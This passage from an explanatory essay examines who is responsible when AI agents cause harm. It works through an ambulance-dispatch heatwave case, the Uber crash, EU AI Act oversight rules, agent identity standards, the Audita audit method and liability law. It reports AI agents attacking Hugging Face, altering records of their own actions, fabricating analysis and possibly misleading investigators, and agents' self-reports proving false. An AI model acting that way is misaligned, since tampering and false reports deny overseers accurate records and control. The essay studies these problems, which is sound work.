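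The test for tracking can also be applied to her approvals. If she would have approved a ranking whether it was good or bad, her approval is only a formality. Fifteen seconds might be enough to catch a ranking that put a sprained ankle above a cardiac arrest, but too little to notice that the model underrated elderly callers who played down their symptoms. Her approval could therefore be a real check on only some kinds of error. The city could find out which by adding twenty deliberately wrong rankings to each shift, without letting them reach the dispatch agents, and counting how many of each kind she stopped.

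Even perfect scores on that test would not have saved the forty people who died, because the rankings did not cause their deaths. The city had put a person in charge of the part of the system that was easiest to show her one item at a time, but nobody was approving the trades between services.

Hiring more supervisors would help with the rankings but might not help with the trades. On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems instead. The named person may then oversee a monitor whose judgements she can't check one by one either. She could still test the monitor, decide what should make it stop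 the agents, and refuse to run the agents without it, though a supervisor working through a queue seldom has these powers.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person blamed protects the system's reputation, and with it the organisation that built the system.

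One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but a light in the control room suggested the valve was shut. The light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators, who had misread what was happening.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a more recent and more difficult case. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown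 object.

Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. It had also programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. These decisions left Vasquez, who was looking at her phone, as the last safeguard.

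Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez bore some of the responsibility. Watching the road was her job, and the safety board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about the boredom that sets in when a car nearly always drives well. Uber's managers had more time to think about that problem than she had to avoid the crash. Charging her was defensible, but it is reasonable to complain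 that nobody else faced criminal charges.

Naming a person in advance could make this worse. In experiments on loan errors, people blamed an employee more when her teammate was an AI system, and a document with her signature would give them another reason to blame her. The organisation would also have an incentive to name someone junior. To avoid this, a city could require that the named person have the authority to suspend the system without asking permission, which few organisations would give to a junior employee.

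### What an overseer needs

In 2024, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. The ambulance supervisor may start her shift with self-control and the right intentions, but she lacks knowledge of the trades and power over them. By the seventh hour, she may also be too tired to control her attention.

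Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets all four conditions is also morally responsible for how she oversees the system. This means an organisation can't fairly make its overseers responsible unless it gives them the time, information and power that would make their oversight work. Faas and colleagues, who ran the delivery drone experiment, agree with Sterz and colleagues that "pseudo-choices" should not satisfy a legal requirement for oversight.

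The main legal requirement of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, which include software that sets priorities for sending out ambulances. Providers must design each system so that people can understand its capacities and limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

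These rules come close to Sterz's conditions, but they don't specify how long an overseer should have for each decision or how many errors she should be able to catch. They require oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. A regulator could reasonably conclude that 15 seconds is too little for a life-or-death ranking, and a city could reply that its supervisor had a stop button and a training certificate. It is also unclear how rules about overseeing one system apply to trades between agents from several services.

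The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ambulance dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. If the heatwave struck a European city in August 2027, Article 14 would not yet apply.

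### Setting the limits beforehand

Baum and colleagues think oversight of AI agents has to happen largely before the agents act, because approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, and looking only at overall results may reveal the harm too late. They describe a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. In one week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She could have approved each of these refusals even though she would never have chosen to neglect her students.

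They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the events that should make it call a person. Afterwards, she would read through what the agent did, look for patterns, and revise the agenda. They call this "anticipatory oversight" and intend it to work alongside live intervention.

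An agenda for the dispatch agents might look like this:

- **Purpose:** keep an ambulance within reach of every resident, including during a surge in calls.
- **Limits:** never lend a vehicle if doing so would leave fewer than two in the district, and count only vehicles that are physically there.
- **Values:** when two districts compete for cover, consider how many frail residents each has as well as how many calls it is making.
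- **Calls for help:** stop all lending and alert the duty manager when any district is down to its last two vehicles.

One manager could supervise this, although nobody could supervise thousands of trades. Baum and colleagues argue that she carries out her duty to guard against harm by maintaining the agenda. An inquiry would therefore ask whether the agenda was good enough for someone in her role and whether she reviewed it as often as the risks required. This is a good answer to Matthias's worry about machines that nobody can predict, because the inquiry would not need to show that she foresaw a particular trade.

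However, this arrangement works only if the agents respond when the agenda changes, revisions take effect quickly, and the records are short and clear enough for the person inspecting them to read. She can't rely on the agents' own reports alone, because Shapira and colleagues found that these can be false. Baum and colleagues conclude that if current systems can't meet these requirements, people should not yet deploy them for high-risk work.

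Another weakness is that the manager learns partly from failures, which is tolerable when the agent wrongly declines a week of meetings but not when it leaves a district without ambulances. Baum and colleagues suggest testing drafts of the agenda in simulations, which would help with foreseeable heatwaves but less with surprises. The approach also assumes a principal, someone whose role gives her the relevant duties and on whose behalf the agent acts. The neighbouring services' agents would follow their own agendas. Unless somebody wrote a regional agenda, the region could run out of ambulances even if each manager's agenda was sensible.

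If people died despite a careful agenda, its author would be answerable but not blameworthy, so the dispute over missing blame would remain.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some people accept responsibility for harm that was not their fault. In a 2022 paper, *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, Kiener asks whether someone could close a responsibility gap just by saying she takes responsibility. In other cases, words can change what people owe one another. A patient who consents to surgery permits the surgeon to cut her, and a person who promises to help a friend move house acquires a duty to help.

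Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame and punishment beforehand for whatever her autonomous weapons did. Kiener rejects this. It is hard to see how agreeing in advance could make the commander deserve punishment for something she could neither foresee nor prevent, any more than an innocent man can become guilty by volunteering for prison. Kiener argues instead that people can make themselves answerable, either before or after the harm happens, which gives others the right to demand an explanation from them.

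In the heatwave case, the head of the ambulance service could tell the families that she would answer for the deaths, whoever had caused them. The families would then not have to pursue three organisations. But her promise would mean little if she could not see company B's records or could not change the contract. If the service wrote the same promise into every supervisor's employment contract, supervisors would not really be making it voluntarily. The junior employee would again take the blame for other people's decisions, even though she had agreed to it in writing.

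Volunteers may also not come forward. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they develop, even when they are not to blame for the harm. He criticises several other solutions, including liability laws and enforceable professional standards, as workarounds that seem arbitrary because an authority imposes them. In his view, the obligation comes from ordinary morality, because developers have a special connection to a system that extends their agency into the world, which he calls "moral entanglement".

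Goetze's comparison with parents who apologise for their child captures something that rules about fault leave out. An engineer at company B who shrugged off the deaths because her code had passed its tests would seem to be missing something. But a child usually has one or two parents, while a dispatch system may have two hundred engineers, some of whom worked on it for a month and left. Goetze also describes how large teams dilute responsibility. Entanglement may explain why all the engineers should care about the deaths without settling which of them should meet the families. The officials who bought the system and put it into use are not computing professionals, and they may have had more influence over what happened than most of the engineers.

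### Naming a company instead

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company, usually the vehicle's manufacturer or software developer, first takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its responsibilities. If the car drives dangerously, the government can fine the company, order it to put things right, or withdraw the authorisation.

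While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". She can't be prosecuted for how it drives, though she must still insure it and see that children wear seat belts. This is a direct attempt to prevent moral crumple zones, and it comes close to what List proposed for high-stakes settings.

Her protection ends, however, if the car signals her to take over and the time allowed runs out. She is then responsible for the driving again, so it matters a great deal whether the warning gives her enough time to look up and understand the road. The immunity also applies only to authorised vehicles, so it would not protect a safety driver testing a prototype, as Vasquez was. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and no court has yet had to decide a case involving a difficult handover.

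A company is in several respects a better choice than an employee, because it can pay compensation, change the software in every car at once, and still be there after its engineers have left. Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation still applies. The Act addresses it only slightly, by requiring the company to nominate an individual responsible for the safety information it gives the government. That is a sensible use of a named person, since she can check what the company discloses but could not control how thousands of cars behave.

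The ambulance service could copy this arrangement to fill the job that nobody had in the heatwave case. Before any agent traded a vehicle, the region could require one organisation to answer for cover across all the services and give it the power to stop the trading.

### Commanders and autonomous weapons

Armies already hold named people responsible for what others do. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, if she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or punish them, and if the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. The knowledge requirement makes this rule fairer than the one under which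 the Allies executed General Yamashita.

This rule is difficult to apply to a machine. A drone can't commit a crime as a human subordinate can, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and nobody can court-martial it afterwards. If a commander launches a weapon that she knows can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, prosecutors may be able to charge her with an unlawful attack of her own. If she had good reason to trust the weapon, she did not know about this flaw and perhaps could not have been expected to know, so Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible applies again.

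Some wrongs would fall outside the rule even if it covered machines. Goetze retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier whose sniper team in Afghanistan saw a small girl reporting their position to Taliban fighters by radio. Nobody suggested shooting her. Scharre thinks that shooting her would have been legal under the law of war but plainly wrong. A drone that followed the law exactly might have shot her, and its commander would not be responsible for a crime because no crime would have been committed.

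Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They disagree about whether existing law has a gap. In March 2026 the chair of the talks told reporters that some states wanted new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to ThePrint. On 4 September a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report on the possible elements of an agreement, according to a United Nations transcript.

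A working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes the draft the experts were considering in August. The draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for weapons whose operation people could predict, trace and explain. Such requirements could strengthen command responsibility, because a commander who has to establish how a weapon behaves before using it will find it harder to claim later that she could not have known what it would do.

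But states read the same words differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the report's references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. On that reading, a commander could set a weapon's limits, launch it and leave it alone. Her control might be meaningful if she had set the limits carefully and knew the weapon well, but a formality if she had just accepted the manufacturer's settings.

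The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to stop machines from killing without human control or accountability. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

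On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result. Until they agree, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is accountable under rules written for human troops.

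## Can identifiers and audit trails show who is responsible?

A manager who promises to answer for a system has to be able to find out what it did. If people die after a district runs out of ambulances, she needs to know which agent lent the ambulances, who allowed it to lend them, what else it did that day, and whether its loans contributed to the deaths. She can find this out only if there is a signed record of each agent's authority, a log of its actions, and a method for working out from the log which action caused the harm. Each agent also needs its own identifier, because even a detailed log is of little use if twenty agents appear in it under the same name.

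### An identifier for each agent

An aircraft's tail number lets an investigator look up that aircraft's repairs and past incidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar number for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session or run of an agent. Two runs of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The number would come with information such as which company runs the system and what incidents it has already caused.

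The identifier would also link an agent to any agents it creates. In one example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates several sub-agents to make them, perhaps through different AI companies. If the phone company records each caller's identifier, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably do this by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time.

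It isn't obvious what an identifier should refer to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent someone has set up with particular instructions and tools, the copy of that agent running at a given moment, and the authority it has received. Investigators trying to find out who lent a district's last ambulance would need to identify the running copy, while engineers trying to prevent a repeat would need to know which model and instructions all the copies shared.

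An identifier should also lead to a person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. This would help only if the owner, like anyone named as responsible, had real authority over the agent.

Identifiers can also point to the wrong person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that criminals could steal them. Chan and colleagues worry that an innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show the system's mistake, and they think investigators should not rely on identifiers alone. The subpostmasters whom British courts convicted on Horizon's figures had much the same difficulty showing that the system was wrong.

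### Who gave the agent its authority?

People already let one program act for them in another. Someone can allow a calendar app to read her bookings from an airline, for example, without giving the app her airline password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend the technology behind this, two widely used protocols called OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, to AI agents. An agent would carry three digital documents, or tokens:

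- **User token:** identifies the person, as an ordinary login does.
- **Agent token:** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **Delegation token:** carries the person's signature, refers to the other two tokens, and states what the agent may do and until when.

Suppose a duty manager signs a token that lets an agent lend two ambulances before midnight. A neighbouring service could check the token and refuse to borrow a third. If someone were harmed, an inquiry could use the token to tell whether the agent had exceeded its authority or the manager had given it too much.

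The permission has to be precise for this to work. "Lend only what we can spare" could be interpreted in many ways. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such instructions into strict rules about what the agent can use, and that the person check the translation. Conventional software would then enforce the rules even if somebody tricked the agent. They acknowledge that people may miss mistakes in a long set of rules, and that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

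Agents that pass on tasks also pass on authority. A proposed standard, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would not allow an agent to pass on more authority than it has. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well, but that no standard in use can verify a chain of several steps.

Even a perfect chain would not have prevented the heatwave deaths. Three agents could each have valid authority to lend one ambulance and together leave a district that had three with none. To prevent this, someone would have to set a limit that all the agents shared.

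### What is in use by the end of 2026?

Most of this technology is still being proposed or tested. In late 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on the subject in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received more than 600 responses.

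In October NIST followed this with ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they say every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, access that people can revoke, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

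The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also held a session on tracing what AI agents do and for whom at its meeting in San Francisco. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that China has announced a national standard for connecting agents that includes a single system for managing their identities, and that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities.

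According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys, which work like shared passwords. When several agents use one key, the log records the key, but investigators can't tell which agent used it.

### Private lives and missing identifiers

An agent's identifier can reveal a lot about its user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. Suppose someone's assistant contacts a clinic, a bank and a divorce lawyer in one afternoon. Under the design that South and colleagues propose, the company that handles the logins could see all three visits. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers could follow an identifier from site to site, and that governments could force companies to reveal the user's identity.

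South and colleagues suggest using a different identifier for each service, or credentials that disclose only what a service needs. Chan and colleagues would let only the authorities see some details, such as the user's name. These are sensible precautions, but somebody still has to keep the list that connects identifiers to people, and others may steal or demand it. Privacy matters less for the ambulance agents because they act for public bodies, although their logs would contain callers' medical details.

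Some agents will have no identifier, because anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave it out. Services could refuse such agents or limit how much these agents can do, but a strict rule would also shut out harmless people who prefer to run their own software. Chan and colleagues would require identifiers mainly for agents that make large payments or contact people.

Requiring agents to carry identifiers does nothing about an agent that breaks into a system, because it doesn't present its identifier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack. Identifiers are more useful where the operator has to cooperate. For example, a city can make them a condition of its contract with company B.

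### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as ambulance dispatch software, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot situations where the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. The Act specifies the minimum contents of the logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the data that produced a match, and who checked the result.

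As adopted in 2024, the Act requires both the provider (Article 19) and the organisation using the system (Article 26) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change that period.

Six months is a short time to keep logs that an inquiry may need. If the heatwave deaths happened in August and the inquiry opened in January, a city that kept its logs for only the minimum period could still produce August's, but it might already have deleted the record of a near miss in June. Subpostmasters needed Horizon's records many years after their convictions. Keeping all logs longer would mean storing more medical information, so a better rule might be to keep ordinary logs briefly and preserve everything relevant as soon as someone reports a near miss or a death.

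The Act also doesn't specify a method for working out who caused what. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system that would do this. They argue that the law requires records but doesn't specify what would make them good enough to settle a dispute.

### How Audita works

Du and Chen designed Audita for factories and warehouses where AI directs machines from several companies, but it could apply to any group of agents that communicate through recorded messages. Every participant, including any human supervisor, signs each message they send. The message must list the earlier messages it responds to and state its intended result, such as moving a crate to a particular robot arm. Recipients acknowledge each message.

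At regular intervals, the recorder seals the messages by calculating a short code from them. The manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same code. If someone later changes a message, the code will no longer match, so nobody can secretly rewrite the record. The seal can't show that a message was true.

People also register each participant's duties in advance, as rules that a computer can check against the participant's messages and the messages it acted on. For example, a program that combines other programs' answers might have to combine them in a specified way. A safety controller might have to send a halt command before anyone enters a robot's work area. If it sends nothing, Audita treats the missing command as a possible cause.

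After an incident, the operator defines the harm exactly, such as a robot coming within a set distance of a worker. The analysis then has four steps.

1. **Keep the commands that took effect.** If a lock stopped a robot arm from moving, the command to move it did not cause the injury, however dangerous it looks in the log.
2. **Give each remaining cause a score.** Audita looks for the smallest sets of messages whose absence would have prevented the harm. The score is 1/(*x* + *w*), where *x* is the number of messages in the set and *w* is the number of other events it has to hold fixed to show that the set mattered. If either of two commands would have been enough, each scores 1/2, as on Chockler and Halpern's measure.
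3. **Run the events again.** Audita repeats the incident without the suspected cause, and reports it as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set amount.
4. **Check the duties.** Audita calls a participant culpable only if it broke a duty and helped to cause the harm.

A participant that caused the harm without breaking a duty is "involved" but not culpable. One that broke a duty without affecting the outcome is faulted for the breach but not for the harm. Du and Chen intend these findings as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, who would still have to decide liability.

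### How well it worked

Du and Chen tested Audita on two kinds of failure. In the first, a team of language models solved school maths problems. One model planned the work, three produced answers, one combined them and one checked the result. The researchers introduced faults that are common in such teams. The second kind consisted of simulated robot accidents, modelled on 42 public records of real ones. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect match.

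| Method | Maths problems | Simulated robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one step at a time and see whether the failure disappears | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Average each participant's contribution over all combinations (Shapley values) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

This version of Audita ran without the correct answers to the maths problems, so an operator could use it in real work. In at least 95% of the failures, a model that gave a wrong answer and the model that combined the answers were both causes, so a method that identifies only one cause would miss one of them nearly every time.

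The researchers also simulated 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible. Audita correctly assigned responsibility to no one, while language models assigned it to someone every time, even though "none" was an allowed answer. An inquiry that just gave its logs to a chatbot and asked who was at fault could easily blame someone who wasn't responsible.

The perfect score on the robot accidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Du and Chen wrote the test and defined its correct answers using the same theory of responsibility as Audita. Someone who doubts that blame should shrink when more participants are involved could reject both the theory and the answers. Du and Chen also tried a reduced version of Audita on 184 failures that other researchers had collected and that nobody could rerun. It named the right agent in about 41% of them, while language models did so in 41% to 51%. Audita's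 advantage therefore depends on being able to repeat the events. An operator can repeat them exactly only if it can freeze every model and setting. If it rents a model that runs on another company's computers, it has to rely on estimates.

Audita's exact method is also slow for large groups. It took about a second with eight possible causes and a minute with fourteen, and each additional cause roughly doubled the time. At that rate, thirty causes would take about seven weeks and forty would take more than a century. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, but it did not wrongly assign that responsibility to anyone else.

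Finally, the harm must happen at a definite moment. Audita could examine the afternoon when a district ran out of ambulances, but not a year in which they arrived four minutes late on average.

### Following the ambulance trades

Suppose the ambulance services had used Audita. The district that ran out of ambulances had three, and company B's agents lent them all within a few seconds. The record would show which agent made each loan, which request the agent was answering and who had authorised it to lend.

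If the inquiry defines the harm as having no ambulance in the district, removing any one loan would have prevented it, so each loan scores 1. If it defines the harm as having fewer than two, preventing it would have required removing two loans, so each scores 1/2. The loans are the same in both cases, so the scores can't be a simple measure of guilt. The inquiry would also have to rerun the afternoon. If, without one loan, the agent would have lent the same ambulance to another service a second later, the district would still have run out, and Audita would not report the original loan as a cause by itself.

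Audita then checks whether any agent broke a duty. Company B's rule was that every loan must leave at least two ambulances on the district's list. The list showed five, because it included two that were still on their way back from earlier loans. The three loans reduced the number listed to four, then three, then two, so every agent kept the rule. At this point, Audita would report that all three loans helped to cause the shortage and that no agent broke a duty.

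That result is still useful because it rules out the supervisor's approvals as a cause of the shortage and shows the families which rule failed. But somebody decided months earlier to count returning ambulances, and the afternoon's messages don't include that decision. To find out whether it was careless, investigators would need the test results, the contract and the emails, and would have to ask people what they knew. A log might show that a manager opened a warning in June, but not whether she understood it, or whether she had asked for a change and her boss had refused.

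A more detailed log would not solve this problem. Du and Chen prove that no test of this kind can both clear everyone who fulfilled their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm, because people and machines sometimes make mistakes even when they follow the rules.

Who writes the duties therefore matters a great deal. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the events, the findings of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. If company B wrote the rules for its own agents, it would have an incentive to write rules they could hardly break. The city could instead write the rules and give a human manager the duty to stop all lending when only two ambulances were physically in the district. If she did nothing, Audita would record the missing command and connect it to her. But Audita can detect a missing command only if someone had a duty to send it, and in the heatwave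 case nobody had the job of watching the trades.

### More records than people can read

METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises with this material. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

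One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the attackers whose transcripts they were reading. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the researchers.

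METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read everything in the time available. Investigators can reduce the problem by checking samples themselves and by using models from more than one company. If each message cited the ones it responds to, they could also skip most of the traffic and focus on the messages that led to the harm.

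The record was also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions, although the changes METR found were only small, obvious tests. Operators can make such tampering harder by storing records where the agents can't reach them and immediately giving copies to an outside body. Audita's seals would also let investigators see that a message had disappeared and who had sent it, but they would not recover the message or help if the record was false from the start.

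### Who controls the investigation?

OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but much of what matters for judging OpenAI's staff was outside its remit. METR also could not use the main model behind the attack. OpenAI used its right to remove confidential information to limit METR to quoting thirty passages of the agents' recorded reasoning.

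METR says the redactions did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and for twice inviting the researchers back to see fuller data. But METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation is likely to face the same pressure.

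The Decoder reports that METR had proposed a more thorough arrangement before it began that work. Companies would keep a record of all serious incidents, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove parts of the training data to find out what caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. But unless a law required companies to follow the arrangement, they could refuse the parts they disliked.

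In other fields, accident investigators can compel companies to hand over evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Elaine Herzberg's death, has this power. A similar body for AI could order companies to preserve their logs on the day of an incident, keep its own copy, and question the people who designed and approved the system. As with Robodebt, though, prosecutors might be unable to use what people admitted to its investigators.

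## Can the law assign responsibility when no one is clearly to blame?

A civil court can order someone to pay for a harm without deciding that anyone deserves blame. Investigators who traced every ambulance trade on the day of the heatwave might find no agent that broke a rule and no employee who did anything very bad, but the families could still sue. Their chances would depend on which liability rule applied, because the rules differ in who pays and what the families must prove.

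### What the families would have to prove

| Rule | What a family must prove | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused the death | Company B or the city, if it was careless |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wrongly caused the death in the course of her work | Her employer, even if it was careful |
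| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the death | The company that made the product |
| Strict liability | Something the rule covers caused the death | Whoever the rule names, even if they were careful |

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of a bill on AI, illustrates negligence with an invented company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company doesn't test how its software handles roadworks. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win a lawsuit because the company owed the public a duty of care, a reasonable company would have run the tests, and the injury was a foreseeable result of skipping them.

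The families could make a similar case against company B if it never tested its agents in very hot weather. They could also argue that the city was careless to let the agents lend vehicles with nobody watching the trades. Company A has a better defence, because its rankings did not cause the shortage.

Suing a public service can be harder than suing a company. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable to a woman with asthma because it had accepted the call and its ambulance arrived far too late. But the court added that different considerations could apply to a complaint about how a service allocates its resources, and the families' complaint would be close to that.

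Causation may be the hardest to prove under any of the four rules. A court normally asks whether the victim would more likely than not have lived with a prompt ambulance. Suppose each of the forty people had a 30% chance of surviving with one. About 12 would have lived, but no family could show that its relative was one of the 12, so every family might get nothing. Some courts, but not all, award partial damages for a lost chance of survival.

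Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that its employee commits in the course of her work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised her well. If a human dispatcher had carelessly lent out the district's last ambulance, the city would probably have to pay, without anyone needing to examine how its managers had behaved. When software lends the ambulance, no employee has done anything wrong at that moment. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's overview *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The city therefore couldn't claim that the software had acted on its own.

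But people who use a tool carefully aren't negligent just because the result is bad. The families would have to show that somebody was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the software, so replacing the dispatcher with software could make their case harder to prove. A legislature could avoid this by making operators pay whenever their software does something that would count as careless if an employee did it.

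Product liability is usually strict, which in many countries means that the maker of a defective product must pay even if it took reasonable care. Company B's agents look defective if they counted ambulances that were still on the road as available. Company B might argue that software is not a product, or that it built what the city asked for. American courts have begun to reject the first argument. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go forward in 2025. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would settle the point by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

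Other strict liability rules cover particular dangers, such as keeping wild animals or blasting with explosives. No such general rule covers dispatch software, so a legislature would have to write one, perhaps along the lines List suggested for high-stakes systems. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the US Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

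Under strict liability, testing an AI agent saves a company money, because a careful company pays as much for each accident as a careless one but has fewer accidents. A common objection is that strict liability rewards carelessness. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, a government agency, argues that a company has no incentive to test its agent if it pays the same whether or not it did. This overstates the problem, but the objection is stronger when somebody else bears the cost, such as an insurer that charges every company the same premium.

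### "The AI did it"

After a death in his family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission", according to the Canadian law firm Lerners.

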